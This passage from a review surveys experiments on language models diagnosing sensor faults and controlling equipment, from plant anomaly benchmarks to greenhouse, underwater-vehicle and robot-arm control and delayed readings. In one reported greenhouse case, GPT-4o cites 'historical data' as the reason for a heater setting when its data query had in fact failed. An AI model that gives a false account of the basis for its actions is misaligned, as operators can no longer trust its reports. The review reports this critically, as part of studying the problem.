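| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
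| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1% | 7.4% | 51.3% | 43.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score on sequences, 67.6%, but flagging every sequence as anomalous would have scored 66.7%. GPT-5 scored only 57.1% but separated normal from anomalous sequences better, flagging anomalous ones more than twice as often as normal ones. GPT-5 was clearly useful on snapshots, where 93% of its alarms were correct.

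That 93% depends on half the snapshots being anomalous. If only 1% were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, Bayes' rule implies that about one alarm in nine would be correct.

Removing repeated and uninformative events from 50 long sequences saved money by cutting the number of tokens by more than half, and most models detected anomalies about as well as before. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped detection more, raising the average F1 to 80.8% on snapshots and 71.2% on sequences in a test with 50 samples of each.

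Models often raised a correct alarm but named the wrong devices. Zou and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of correctly named devices by the number of devices in the model's answer, the correct answer, or both. A model that names the one faulty device and two unaffected ones scores 1/3. The best average was 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences. GPT-5-mini graded the models' explanations for a sample of 100 anomalous snapshots. It rated 74% of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations acceptable, and fewer than 70% for most models.

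The benchmark puts stuck and drifting sensors in the same category as failed thermostats and ageing devices. The published scores don't separate them, so they don't show how often models correctly attributed a fault to a sensor. In one of the benchmark's examples, a humidifier runs while the humidity reading keeps falling. Either the humidifier or the humidity sensor could be broken, and an assistant should know which before it orders a new humidifier.

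### Robot arms

*FactoryBench* (2026) uses recordings of real robot arms that pick up objects, drive screws and insert pegs. Its 69,691 questions fall into four levels: the state of the machine, the effects of an intervention, what would have happened otherwise, and what to do. A typical prompt describes the robot and gives three to six seconds of data from about 30 channels, sampled ten times a second, for a total of up to almost 2,000 numbers.

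Six models answered a balanced set of 3,000 questions. Since a guess is more likely to be right in some formats than in others, the scores on the first three levels are corrected for chance:

corrected score = (s − E) / (1 − E)

Here s is the raw score and E is the score expected from guessing, so 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means a perfect score. The decision level uses a different scale, with half a point for the right cause and a full point if the remedy is also right. The baseline in the table combines simple trend lines with random guesses.

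| Level | Example of a question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | When does the lifting phase begin? | 11.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Intervention | In what order will these signals appear after a collision? | 14.6% | 6.9% | −0.2% |
| Counterfactual | What would the torque have been with a wrong payload setting? | 45.7% | 27.5% | 6.2% |
| Decision | Is anything wrong, and how would you fix it? | 15.9% | 21.5% | – |

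The counterfactual scores are high partly because one type of question involves predicting future values, and the margin of error allowed is so wide that continuing the recent trend scores 37%.

The state questions were answerable, despite the models' low scores. A robotics expert who could use any tool except a language model got 96% of the points on a sample of state questions and 98% on intervention questions, before correction for chance. The best model got 71% and 66% on the same items. An earlier check with 400 questions suggests that models hardly used the readings to answer state questions. When random noise replaced the readings, the state scores of four models stayed the same or rose slightly. Their counterfactual scores fell by 8 to 18 points, so they had been using the readings for those questions.

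Models may encode some information about faults that their answers don't reflect. *FactoryBench* reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activations of one open model, could often detect whether a fault was present even when the model's answers were worse than chance. The classifier could not reliably identify the type of fault.

GPT-5.1 did no better overall with tools than without them. It gained about 20 points on the state questions where it used a program for calculations. With a separate forecasting model, it lost 10.5 points on counterfactual questions, mostly because it copied the forecasts without checking them.

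At the decision level, GPT-5.1 recognised faults that caused a violent change, such as a collision with a rigid object, for which it averaged 0.67 points out of 1, but it scored zero on subtler faults such as a missing screw or an unstable mounting. It correctly reported no anomaly in only 14% of normal recordings, so a plant that acted on its diagnoses would often stop a healthy robot.

The faults in *FactoryBench* are mainly collisions, gripper failures and wrong settings, so it does not test whether a model can identify a broken sensor. The wrong settings are the closest to a sensor fault, because the machine and its instruments work but a number in the software is wrong. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.31 points when an engineer had entered the wrong payload mass, and 0.04 when the position of the tool was wrong. It tended to list eight to twelve general suggestions, such as slower movement. It gave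 one fully correct answer across 143 such questions, and the other five models gave none.

GPT-5.1 led at the decision level despite reading the signals less well than Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because its training data included more industrial manuals. Knowledge of machines is therefore a different ability from reading their data. A model may correctly state that a blocked filter reduces airflow and still fail to detect the reduction in a table of numbers. FailureSensorIQ, a 2025 benchmark by Constantinides and colleagues, mainly tests knowledge of machines, using questions about how sensors relate to failures. It also checks whether a model's answers hold up when the questions are changed slightly. AssetOpsBench, by Patel and colleagues, tests whether teams of agents can carry out maintenance tasks for industrial equipment.

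### Models of late 2026

The most recent models in these tests did much better than chance but worse than a simple statistical method. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Each prompt contained a numerical summary of 52 variables, a comparison with normal runs and definitions of the possible faults. The model had to choose between normal operation and five faults, all equally common.

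On average, the seven models were right in 64.67% of runs, compared with about 17% for guessing. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was right in 83.33% after training on labelled runs from the same simulation, and one of the models matched it. The models were set to low reasoning effort for these tests, and a high setting raised the average accuracy of four of them by 5.2 points. Zhou and Yu found no such benefit in 2024, although they used different data and asked for reasoning in the prompt. Kim found no reliable gain from more reasoning on a second dataset, of bearing vibrations.

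Kim then added the regression's diagnosis to the prompt. As when two gauges disagree, the model has to choose which source to rely on. Average accuracy rose to 77.43% but stayed below that of the regression alone. The models kept a wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where only the regression had been right, and gave up a right answer in 15 of the 99 where only the model had been right.

The averages combine models that behaved in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a correct answer when the regression's diagnosis was wrong, but it never accepted a correction either. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of corrections but kept only a quarter of its correct answers when the regression was wrong. A model with calibrated distrust would both keep its correct answers and accept corrections. Directly instructing the models to weigh the two sources and defer to neither reduced lost correct answers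 from 15 to 6 but increased missed corrections from 140 to 161, so the models kept their own answers more often but were no better at distinguishing wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

Models held to correct answers more firmly when Kim gave them a physically meaningful quantity and explained it. One description of the bearing vibrations gave the energy in broad frequency bands. Another gave the signal strength at the frequencies that particular defects produce, and explained which defect each frequency indicates. With the second description, wrong advice made models abandon a correct diagnosis less often, by about 25 percentage points on average. For the chemical plant, simply grouping the same measurements by subsystem had no clear effect.

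*S2S-FDD* (2026) applies a similar idea to industrial processes. Its prompt describes each reading by its deviation from a predicted value and lets the model request more data on any sensor. The model then chooses from a list of known faults, so it can attribute a problem to a sensor only if the list includes a sensor fault.

### Telling a bad sensor from a bad machine

In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) tested whether language models could identify why a reading had departed from its expected course. The data came from simulations of a tank level and of the temperature in a heated vessel. In each of 260 incidents, the cause was a change in the process, a faulty instrument or corruption of the reading on its way from the instrument to the software. The models could also answer that the cause was undetermined.

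Four small models that run on a single graphics card answered in two conditions. In one they saw only the 21 to 80 readings around the event. In the other they saw the findings of a set of conventional detectors, for example that a level had moved by 7.43 times its normal noise within five samples, but not the detectors' conclusion. The table gives the number of correct answers for the detectors and for two of the models:

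| Who decided, and from what | Process (of 60) | Instrument (of 100) | Data path (of 100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 54 | 80 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, detectors' findings | 38 | 87 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, detectors' findings | 55 | 61 | 20 | 52.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, readings only | 0 | 99 | 0 | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, readings only | 55 | 43 | 9 | 41.2% |

Qwen 2.5 7B identified 99 of the 100 instrument faults from the readings alone, but only because it attributed 259 of the 260 incidents to the instrument. Used as a supervisor, it would have classified every real change in the tank as a bad reading. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, did almost the same. Mistral 7B answered "undetermined" 190 times and was right in 5% of incidents. Only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model varied its answers much, and it tended to miss corrupted data.

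Even when given the detectors' findings, the models often mistook corrupted data for a faulty instrument. In some of these cases the distinction is a matter of convention, because an impossible value can come from an electrical fault in the sensor or a conversion error in software, and one channel of data may not show which. However, the prompts defined the categories. The detectors also had information that their written findings only summarised, such as how fast the quantity could plausibly change.

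The comparison favours the detectors because Klymenko developed them on the same simulator and chose the incidents from events they had already detected. The language models Klymenko tested were also much older and smaller than those in Kim's study, which covered only faults in the process or the machine. Neither study shows how well a leading model of late 2026 can tell a faulty sensor from a faulty machine.

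### Looking for faults and running a plant

In all these studies, the researcher tells the model what to look for. Lee and colleagues ask whether there is "evidence of any anomalies". Klymenko tells the models that a reading has departed from its expected course and asks only for the cause. Such prompts direct the model's attention to the data and encourage it to report a problem, which may explain some of the false alarms. An agent that runs a plant receives a control task instead, such as keeping the tank level between 0.50 m and 2.50 m at the lowest cost. It might recognise a frozen level reading if asked about it, but use that reading to set the inflow if not asked.

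A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a sensible action. A model could label the level sensor faulty and then choose an inflow based on that sensor's reading. However, an agent controlling a live system can test a sensor in ways that recorded data doesn't allow, such as closing the inlet for a minute to see whether the level reading responds.

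## Experiments with faulty sensors in a closed loop

In a closed loop, a conventional controller can hide a sensor fault. Suppose a controller uses a pressure sensor to hold a reactor at 3.0 bar by adjusting a vent valve, and the sensor begins to read 0.3 bar too low. The controller closes the valve until the reading returns to 3.0. The true pressure is then 3.3 bar, and the only sign of the fault is that the valve is further closed than usual. A language model that supervises the reactor and reads only the pressure gets a normal value. The valve position would be an ambiguous clue, because the controller would also close the valve if gas production fell.

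Few experiments have given a language model a bad sensor reading while it was controlling a system. Most closed-loop studies simulate equipment faults with sensors that work correctly, and other software usually detects the fault before it calls the model.

### Control with correct readings

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) of Imperial College London built a rig from two small heater boards. A language model had to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. The fan disturbed the process, but the temperature readings were correct. The model proposed a power for each heater. Other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and whether each power was between 0 and 0.3 W. They sent proposals that failed a check back for another attempt.

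The table gives the average error in degrees, weighted by time. PID is a conventional controller that responds to the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2.12 |

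GPT-3.5 came fairly close to PID on the real heaters but took an average of 34 seconds per decision over 53 decisions, compared with 12 seconds in the simulation, which paused during each decision. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute most of the difference to the real heaters, which kept running under the previous command while the model revised a rejected proposal. Although the sensors were working correctly, the new temperatures then conflicted with the model's predictions, and it needed more attempts.

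The models were also poor at predicting temperatures. In one comparison, a model's error grew from 0.09 degrees when predicting 3 seconds ahead to 3.31 degrees when predicting 30 seconds ahead. This matters for fault detection because any error in the prediction carries over into the residual. An agent that checked a healthy sensor against the 30-second prediction would find a discrepancy of more than three degrees and might conclude that the sensor was faulty.

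Some of the errors came from ignoring heat loss, and others from calculating a long period in a single step. In one printed calculation, the model starts with a heater at 289.5 K in surroundings at 293.2 K and predicts that it will cool to 284.7 K, although an object colder than its surroundings warms up. The model also did not comment on the starting value, which was suspicious because a fan cannot cool a heater below the temperature of the air it blows.

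In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), GPT-4o controlled a 100 W heater and a fan in a greenhouse about half a metre wide, with a live plant inside. The readings were again correct. In the simplest version, the prompt contained the target temperature, the current temperature and the temperature outside, and GPT-4o chose a heater setting from 0 to 1 and switched the fan on or off. In other versions it could also search a database of earlier experiments or test settings on a predictive model. All versions followed the target, and the extra tools changed the style of control more than its accuracy. The simplest prompt contained no past temperatures, so a frozen thermometer would have produced the same prompt as a greenhouse at a steady temperature.

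In one case, the model had to warm the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31.0 °C, using an earlier experiment as a guide, but the query for the old measurements failed. The model still set the heater to 0.75 and turned on the fan, which was an odd choice because the air outside was almost six degrees colder. It cited "historical data" as the reason. No software caught the error at the time. Rasheed and colleagues found it by comparing the stated reason with the log, and they suggest that the software should block any action for which the model has retrieved no evidence.

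The language model could also misjudge data it did receive. In another decision, the target was 30 °C, and the predictive model forecast 30.08 °C at full heating power and 28.93 °C at a setting of 0.8. According to Rasheed and colleagues' summary, the controller treated 0.8 as the setting closest to the target. It chose 0.8, reasoning that full power might overshoot.

### An underwater vehicle with a biased velocity sensor

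Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, tested a system in which ordinary code detects possible faults and a language model plans the response. The system, LASSA, steered a 1.8 m long underwater vehicle around a lake. The code compared the vehicle's estimated position with its planned route ten times a second, and called the model if the two differed by more than 3 m in five consecutive comparisons. It could also call the model in response to a large heading error or a warning from a sensor on the rudder.

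For the fault test, Chen and colleagues removed the lower rudder before launch. They set the first route's turns to a radius of 4 m, knowing that the damaged vehicle needed about 10 m, to ensure it would leave the route. The alarm went off at the first turn. The model then widened the turns to 12 m and halved the speed to 1 knot. Other software confirmed that the new route was feasible, and the vehicle completed its mission. Chen and colleagues report one run with the rudder missing and one with it in place.

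This was a process fault, and the position data reflected it correctly, but a wrong position would have set off the same alarm. The vehicle's GPS receiver has a stated accuracy of 10 m, more than three times the alarm threshold, and the measured deviation reached 2.8 m even in the run without a fault. A position error within the receiver's specification could therefore have caused the software to query the model for a way around a fault that did not exist.

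In a separate simulation, the fault was in a sensor, the vehicle's Doppler velocity log, which uses sound to measure speed over the bottom. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining imperfect measurements, estimated the position from this speed and from GPS, weighting each instrument according to its assumed noise level. From the fifteenth step on, the velocity sensor reported a false sideways speed of 0.8 m/s. Since the steps were two seconds apart, this added 1.6 m of false movement per step, which the GPS data partly corrected.

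With fixed weights, the sideways error in the estimated position peaked at about 3.3 m. In the other group, the model changed the filter's settings after the software detected a fault, and the error peaked at about 0.8 m. Among other changes, the model multiplied the assumed variance of the velocity sensor's noise by 20 and halved that of the GPS. If two instruments measured the same quantity and started with equal weights, those two changes would reduce the suspect instrument's share of the total weight from 50% to about 2%.

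The model responded sensibly to a sensor fault, but it is unclear how much of the diagnosis it made itself. The alarm rule Chen and colleagues describe checks position, heading and the rudder, and they don't explain why the model attributed the fault to the velocity sensor rather than the GPS. If the GPS had been at fault, the same change would have made the estimate worse. They compared the model only with a filter that never adjusts its weights, although conventional software can reduce the weight of a sensor whose readings keep conflicting with the others.

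In a third test, a simulated current pushed the vehicle sideways at 0.3 m/s. After about 34 seconds the vehicle was 10 m off its route, and the model responded with a new route and a rudder correction of 11.5 degrees. A current and a biased velocity sensor can both appear in the data as sideways speed, but GPS confirms the movement only if the current is real. Chen and colleagues ran the two cases as separate scenarios and did not test whether the model would mistake one for the other.

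It is also unclear which model produced these results. Chen and colleagues describe an open model with 10 to 30 billion parameters for the lake tests, but also say that they selected Kimi K2.5, which is far larger.

### Process plants with a separate fault detector

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, define the prompt for an agent that helps a chemical plant recover from faults:

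p_t = Φ(x_t, f_t, R(K, x_t, f_t), h_t)

Here p_t is the prompt at time t, x_t is the state of the plant and f_t is the fault that a separate detector has reported. R retrieves relevant facts from K, a database about the plant, and h_t contains the reasons a validator rejected earlier proposals. Φ combines all of these into text. Because f_t is an input, the model only proposes a response and does not have to discover the fault.

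The same group tested this design in Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, on two simulated plants. The first had four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump, and mixed liquids in a fixed sequence. Conventional software detected each fault and passed its type to the model, which chose the next stage of the sequence and the pumps and valves to activate. Each model had ten runs per fault:

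| Fault | Location | GPT-4.1-mini succeeded | GPT-4o-mini succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | Process | 10 | 10 |
| Worn pump | Process | 10 | 5 |
| Clogged pipe | Process | 10 | 10 |
| Leak | Process | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty sensor | Sensor | 10 | 6 |

When a sensor was faulty, GPT-4o-mini sometimes sent the liquid through the bypass although the normal route still worked. It treated the faulty sensor as an equipment failure, even though the prompt identified the type of fault. Six of the ten runs needed a correction, and feedback from the validator led to a successful one in only two of them. With the worn pump, the model chose the right stage but also switched on the pump that it should have left off.

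Ten runs are too few for a firm comparison. If the two models were equally good at handling the faulty sensor, chance would produce a gap of at least four runs in about 9% of such tests. Still, GPT-4o-mini's failures show that an agent can correctly identify a sensor as faulty and then act wrongly anyway.

The second plant was a chemical reactor, and all three of its faults were in the process. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The models differed most when a cooling valve was stuck almost closed, with GPT-4.1-mini succeeding in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in four. When the reactor lost cooling capacity, a good remedy was to reduce the inflow so that the reaction produced less heat. If the temperature sensor had instead been reading too high, the same remedy would have cut production needlessly. The simulation that checked each proposal started from the measured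 state of the plant, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a newer study from the Imperial College group, simulated a plant that makes acetone, with 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions. The simulation can represent many faults, including a biased pressure sensor, failed pumps, leaks and lost cooling. A statistical program looked for abnormal patterns in the measurements, and language model agents then did the rest of the diagnosis and proposed a response.

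The study covered 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, and a check on each proposed action, it stopped in five to eight. This recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of an estimated $399,000 loss. Some of the remaining stops were unavoidable. In four scenarios with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running. The totals for stops and losses combine all the faults, so they don't show whether the agents recognised the biased pressure sensor. The agents might also have prevented a stop despite a wrong diagnosis, for example by reducing the feed, which relieves several problems.

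### A robot arm with delayed readings

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) compared Llama 3, an open model from 2024, with a scripted planner in October 2026. Each planner controlled a simulated robot arm in 75 episodes, in which the arm had to pick up a red block and place it in a marked zone. The planner received the block's position once, at the start of each episode, and returned a complete list of movements. Both planners faced the same starting positions and random events.

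| Condition | Where the fault was | Scripted planner | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delayed position | Sensor data | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | Process | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target position shifted out of reach | Commands to the arm | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Delay and slipping grip | Sensor data and process | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Damaged plan text | Model's output | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

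In the first five rows, both planners succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes and both failed in the other 27. Excluding the episodes without a fault, both succeeded in 23 of 50. Joy concludes that the language model had "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under these disturbances, but the experiment cannot support that conclusion for bad readings.

The delays were too short to affect the grasp. Joy had planned delays of about 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner requested the position. The block had dropped onto the table during that time, so the old reading placed it 2.5 cm too high. The gripper opens 8 cm wide and can tolerate an error of about 3.5 cm, so a planner that used the old position would pick up the block as reliably as one that detected the delay. Joy did not measure whether Llama 3 detected it. The scripted planner could not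 have, because it took the true position directly from the simulator.

The other faults in the 60 episodes occurred after planning. The grip slipped while the arm was lifting the block, and it slipped in the same episodes for both planners because they had the same random events. The target shift changed the commands on their way to the arm. Each planner made only one plan per episode, so neither could observe the problem and try again. The equal scores therefore mainly reflect the design of the test.

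Over all 75 episodes, the scripted planner succeeded in 64% and Llama 3 in 44%. The entire 20-point gap comes from the episodes in the last row of the table, in which Joy's software deleted required fields from the model's JSON output or cut the text short. A checker then rejected the damaged plan, and the arm did not move. The scripted planner passed its plan to the arm's software as program objects, so it had no JSON text to damage.

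Even this result is partly unexplained, because all ten of Llama 3's episodes at the lowest and middle settings failed. Joy's formula gives a 46% chance of damage at the lowest setting and 73% at the middle one. If the formula had worked as described, the chance of damaging all ten plans would have been less than 1%.

### Sensor error, decision error and outcome

Joy's delay test produced an error in the sensor data that had no effect on the result. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, measured this kind of difference directly, in an August 2026 simulation without a language model. In 20 zones of simulated buildings, a simple rule increased the ventilation by 80% whenever the carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm). A reference controller applied the same rule to the true concentration. Comparing the two separates three quantities:

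- Sensor error is the difference between the reading and the true concentration.
- Decision error occurs when the rule, using the reading, chooses a different action from the reference controller.
- Outcome error is the resulting difference in air quality, energy use or comfort.

A large sensor error does not always cause a wrong decision. The rule still increases ventilation if the sensor reads 1,200 ppm when the true level is 1,300, but an error of only 20 ppm changes the decision if the sensor reads 990 when the true level is 1,010.

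Saad Saoud made 100 runs with normal drift and 50 with drift eight times as strong. Each run covered 30 days, with a decision every 15 minutes. The table also includes a controller that used the median of the last three readings to smooth out noise. Outcomes are relative to the reference controller.

| Drift and controller | Mismatched decisions | Time above 1,000 ppm, percentage points | Loss of comfort, on a scale of 100 |
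|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, latest reading | 2.59% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Eight times normal, latest reading | 7.00% | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Normal, median of three readings | 6.31% | −0.08 | 0.11 |

Stronger drift almost tripled the number of mismatched decisions but barely changed the air. The ventilation did matter, since without any increase the average concentration was 1,416 ppm, compared with 1,037 under the reference controller. But needless and missed increases partly cancelled out, and a single mistake had a limited effect because the air changes slowly. The simulation moves the concentration towards its new equilibrium by a fraction

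α = 1 − exp(−Δt/τ)

in each interval. With an interval Δt of 15 minutes and a time constant τ of 45 minutes, α is 28%. Suppose the people in a zone would eventually raise the level by 1,000 ppm above the outdoor air with normal ventilation, and by 556 ppm with increased ventilation. Missing one increase leaves the level 126 ppm too high after 15 minutes. If the later decisions are correct, only about 33 ppm of that remains an hour later.

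Smoothing made the decisions worse because it delayed them. If the last three readings are 960, 990 and 1,020 ppm, the latest has crossed the threshold, but the controller waits because their median is 990. An agent that averages its readings could make the same mistake. Saad Saoud also tested a more elaborate controller, which rejected sudden jumps and used occupancy when readings were missing. It included the same median filter and did no better.

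*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle, with a robot or in simulation. The model sometimes did worse at solving the puzzle when its observations were more accurate. One possible explanation is that random errors in the observations interrupted loops in which the model kept repeating the same action. Someone looking only at the success rate would conclude that the model coped well with bad observations, when it may not have recognised them as bad.

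The small effects in the building depend on the type of error. Saad Saoud simulated drift that moved up and down at random, and names constant bias as an important case still to test. A sensor that always read 200 ppm too low would delay every increase in ventilation until the true level reached 1,200 ppm, and no errors in the other direction would offset the delay.

Du and Chan give a more general condition for language models that choose the settings of a conventional controller. The error in the controller's action satisfies

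‖Δκ‖ ≤ L_κ ‖δ‖

where δ is the error in the model's settings and L_κ is the controller's sensitivity to them. If the conventional loop can withstand small disturbances and δ stays within a known bound, the system remains within some distance of its intended behaviour. That distance grows with the size of the bound and the time between calls to the model.

A false reading can make the settings badly wrong, so they need a separate bound, such as a limit on what the model may request. That limit may still be too loose. In the 3-metre tank, an inflow of 150 litres per minute was the right response to a leak but made the tank overflow when the level sensor was faulty. A limit high enough to handle the leak would therefore not have prevented the overflow.

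## Experiments with out-of-date readings

A stale reading was correct when the sensor measured it, so it usually looks plausible. A language model has no clock, so it cannot tell how old the reading is unless the prompt gives both the time of the measurement and the current time. Without both times, a level of 1.20 m measured two seconds ago looks the same as one measured two hours ago.

Three delays can separate a measurement from the action based on it:

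- The age on arrival is the time between the measurement and the moment the value enters the prompt.
- The thinking time is how long the model takes to reply.
- The time since the last look is how long the agent goes on using a reading already in its prompt, for example while it works on another task.

In the tank with a floor area of 1 m², an inflow of 50 litres per minute and an outflow of 20 raise the level by 3 cm a minute. Suppose the sensor measures 1.20 m at 14:00, the value enters the prompt at 14:02, and the model's reply takes effect 40 seconds later. By then the level has risen by

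(2 + 40/60) min × 3 cm/min = 8 cm

The true level is 1.28 m. An agent told to close the inlet at 1.25 m would see a reading of 1.20 m and leave it open. If it used the same reading ten minutes later, when the true level would be 1.58 m, it would still leave the inlet open.

An agent that knew these times and the flows could add the missing 8 cm itself. It could not do this for sudden changes, such as a pump that stops. For these, Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give the probability that a fact still holds when the agent acts:

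P = e^(−λ × Δ_fresh) × e^(−λ × Δ_act)

Here λ is the average rate of change, Δ_fresh is the age of the evidence when the agent decides, and Δ_act is the time from the decision to the action. Suppose a pump starts or stops once every ten minutes on average, and Δ_act is the 40 seconds. A two-minute-old report of the pump's state then has a 77% chance of still being correct when the action happens. A brand-new report has a 94% chance, and no improvement to the sensor or the network can raise that figure.

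No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model that controls equipment notices an old timestamp or a repeated value. The closest test was Joy's delayed block position, which was only half a second old. The evidence on each kind of delay comes from other settings, mainly games, simulated homes and chat.

### Delay while the model thinks

Du and Chan treat thinking time as a delayed measurement, a problem control engineers have long studied. If a model takes time τ to reply, the settings it delivers at time t_k are based on data from t_k − τ. Those settings stay in force until the next reply, at least τ later, when the data behind them are at least 2τ old. If the tank's agent makes one 40-second call after another, and each reading is two minutes old on arrival, the reading behind a setting is 3 minutes 20 seconds old by the time that setting is replaced. The level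 can rise by 10 cm in that time.

Delay can also make a controller unstable. In the simplest textbook case, a controller corrects an error e at a rate proportional to the error it last saw:

de/dt = −k × e(t − D)

Here D is the total delay and k is the strength of the correction. The error dies out only if k × D is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 2 minutes 40 seconds, k must stay below 0.59 per minute, so the controller can correct a 10 cm error by at most 5.9 cm per minute. A stronger correction would continue after the error had gone, and each overshoot would be larger than the last.

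For more complicated systems, Du and Chan point to Lyapunov–Krasovskii functionals, which are quantities calculated from the system's present state and recent history. If an engineer can prove that such a quantity always shrinks, the system is stable for delays up to a known length. Du and Chan offer their own stability condition for language models as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal proofs the field's central open problem.

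An action can become unsafe while a model is still choosing it. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, gave models text descriptions of six types of game, including Snake and Tetris. Each game continued under the previous command while the model chose the next one. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model received the description. The model took 824 milliseconds to reply, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it moved down before it turned, and the turn killed it.

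GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds per reply on average, while Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions, took about half a second. When the games paused for each reply, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since no model averaged more than 16.62. Jev improved to 24.19 after GPT-6.1 Sol studied its failures between games and wrote instructions for it.

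*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) found a similar gap with 100 small games that models saw as screenshots. GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of them at normal speed, 57% when the games ran 64 times slower and 75% when they paused. Raising the reasoning effort from low to very high increased Astra's pass rate from 58% to 66% in versions that did not require quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed. When Astra could write programs that watched the screen and clicked for it between its replies, an arrangement similar to supervisory control, it solved 31% at normal speed.

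These failures may occur partly because models rarely practise under time pressure. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) explains that in the usual training for reasoning, the environment stands still until the model acts.

Even short delays can matter when a robot is moving. *Homeward* (2026) reports simulations in which programs chose a robot's movements from camera images and joint positions. The programs' success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old. In another test, which added the study's own image-correction method, the robot held still for a quarter of a second after each observation. Success rates then changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points on two sets of tasks, although objects continued to move. Much of the drop in success may therefore have come from the robot's own movement making its observations out of date.

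A language model that runs on the same computer as the sensor software can also delay readings before they enter its prompt. In one robot test in *EdgePace* (2026), sensor processing missed 15% of its deadlines while a model was running. A scheduler that gave priority to urgent sensor work cut missed deadlines by 55 to 86% across three comparisons, but slowed the model to 57 to 79% of its previous speed.

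### Approvals that expire

Some systems ask a second language model to approve an action before the equipment carries it out, which adds another delay during which a correct approval can become wrong. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this effect in five simulated computer systems. They used a fixed rule to check whether each action was acceptable when the system proposed it and again eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the initially acceptable actions were no longer acceptable at the second check.

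Shraga and colleagues then estimated how long each approval would last:

lifetime = distance to the limit / recent change per step

If the tank's level is 10 cm below its limit and has been rising by 3 cm a minute, an approval to leave the inlet open lasts 3 minutes 20 seconds. The software rejected any approval older than its estimated lifetime, counting from the original measurement rather than from the approval. The share of accepted approvals that had expired fell to between 0 and 1.8%. In a simulated network of connected devices, this rule did not reduce the system's average reward, which stayed at −960. A fixed age limit for all approvals reduced it to −1,200, because age alone does not reliably show whether an approval still holds. The estimate can be wrong if the process suddenly changes faster than before.

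In those experiments, the fixed rule gave the approvals. A separate test on the same network used four language models instead: Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Eight steps later, between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong. Some had been wrong from the start, so these figures do not measure the effect of delay alone.

### Deciding whether to look again

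An agent that already has a reading in its prompt must decide whether to use it or request a new one. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this decision with TicToc, a dataset covering chat and tool use in 76 scenarios. A few of the scenarios resemble telemetry, such as live weather sensors and a monitor of patients' vital signs, but the models did not control any machinery.

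In each conversation, an assistant calls a tool to look something up or make a change, such as a booking. Later the user asks a question that the assistant could answer from the earlier result, if it still holds. The researchers wrote four example conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more from them. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 1,864. The researchers gave every message a time, using realistic reading and typing speeds, and made three versions of each conversation with different gaps before the last question. The average gap depended on how fast the information changes:

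| Information | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
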